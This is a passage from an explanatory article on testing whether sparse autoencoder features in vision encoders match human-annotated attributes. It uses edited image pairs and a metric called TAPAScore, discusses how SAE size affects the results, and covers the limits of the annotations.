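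Klotz and colleagues also tested the metrics on untrained SAEs and random activations. Their matching score fell clearly in both cases, whereas the Monosemanticity Score hardly changed. Another common metric, which measures whether images with similar encoder vectors also have similar SAE activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This is possible because random weights can preserve similarities between vectors without producing meaningful features.

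In a third comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each attribute directly on the encoder's vectors. Every SAE's matching score was well below the classifiers' score, so the encoders represent many attributes that no group of up to three features captures well. For such an attribute, a labeller might find no feature that its name accurately describes.

### Changing one thing in the picture

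A feature can match an attribute that only tends to appear alongside what the feature responds to, so Klotz and colleagues also tested the matches on their edited image pairs, which they made with the image-editing model Flux2. For birds, they gave Flux2 the original photograph and a second one showing the desired attribute, and it changed, for example, a solid breast to a spotted one. For COCO, Flux2 only removed objects, because adding them could produce implausible pictures, such as a car in a dining room. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained.

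The test records whether each matched group is active before and after the edit. A group's change is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. The score, called TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

Suppose 100 edits turn birds' solid breasts into spotted ones. The group for "spotted" switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, an average change of 0.35. The group for "solid" switches off in 30 and on in 10, an average change of −0.20. The score is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for birds but 1 for COCO, because COCO edits never add anything.

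The score for response to edits was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, and it separated them from trained SAEs more clearly than any other metric did. For trained SAEs, it sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the matching score. On birds with CLIP vectors, the top-k SAEs matched the annotations increasingly well up to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved for every SAE type up to about 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for BatchTopK and top-k SAEs, while for JumpReLU it declined only at 4,096. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 but scored lower overall.

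Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. I would apply that advice cautiously to other SAEs. Their smallest SAEs have fewer features than the encoder's vectors have entries, while SAEs in other studies often have tens of thousands of features. The bird data set is also small, and two of the SAE types rebuilt new bird images less accurately as they grew, a sign of overfitting. Overfitting can't fully explain why larger SAEs responded less to edits, since reconstruction on COCO kept improving while the response declined. With DINOv2 the decline was mostly milder, and on birds the Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest size.

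### A name that fits the data set

Across all the SAEs, features that matched human annotations better also tended to respond better to edits on bird images. On COCO, match quality and response to edits were uncorrelated for groups of features and negatively correlated for single features. A good match on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a feature's name is right, even when the name comes from human annotations.

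In one COCO SAE, a feature was matched to the label "sports ball". The four images that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The annotations support "sports ball" because it fits many tennis pictures, but "tennis" looks like a better label. The feature would probably stay active if an edit removed the ball and left the court and the racket.

Another group, matched to orange upperparts, was active on birds with orange underparts, so its label had the right colour but the wrong location. Editing an image to move the orange from the back to the belly would show this error directly, but changing the back from orange to brown might not.

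### What the edits and annotations leave open

Image editing is unreliable. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 COCO pairs that had passed the classifier's check, mostly because part of the object was still there. They kept only pairs that a person had approved. For birds, people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged, and a later blind check rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged ones. The reviewers' standards also seem to have varied. The original review removed about 8% of the flagged bird pairs, but the blind check rejected 21% of a sample of them.

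Some edits may also change more than they should. For attributes that an edit was not meant to change, the researchers found that the matched groups still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO, which they consider low. The switching could come from unintended changes to the picture or from features that react to small differences, and it is not possible to tell which from these figures. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in TAPAScore, so a group can score reasonably well while being fairly unstable.

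The annotations contain errors too. One bird with a striped breast was not annotated as having one, which counted against features that were correctly active. The SAE also missed a rare attribute. None of the four strongest images for the group matched to purple underparts showed them, probably because the SAE had seen too few examples to learn them.

A more basic limit is that the study tests matches to a fixed list of attributes, not labels written by a model. The bird list has 312 attributes, each matched to at most three features, so at least 3,160 of the 4,096 features in the largest bird SAEs have no match. For COCO, at least 3,856 have none. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent backgrounds or simple visual properties. A vision-language model might describe those features correctly, but this method would not show it. Testing a free-text label would require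 edits designed for that label, such as removing the graffiti from a freight car, and people to confirm that each edit worked.

Some features may have no everyday name. *AutoPsych*, a framework for automating perception experiments, similarly objects that tests run by language models only cover concepts that words can describe. People can be tested without words, as in a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues that Oikarinen and colleagues describe. Raters saw the images that activated a neuron most and least strongly, then predicted which new images would activate it strongly. If people can do this for a feature but every written label scores badly, the labels are failing to express the pattern that the feature follows, whereas a better labeller may not help if people can't do it either.
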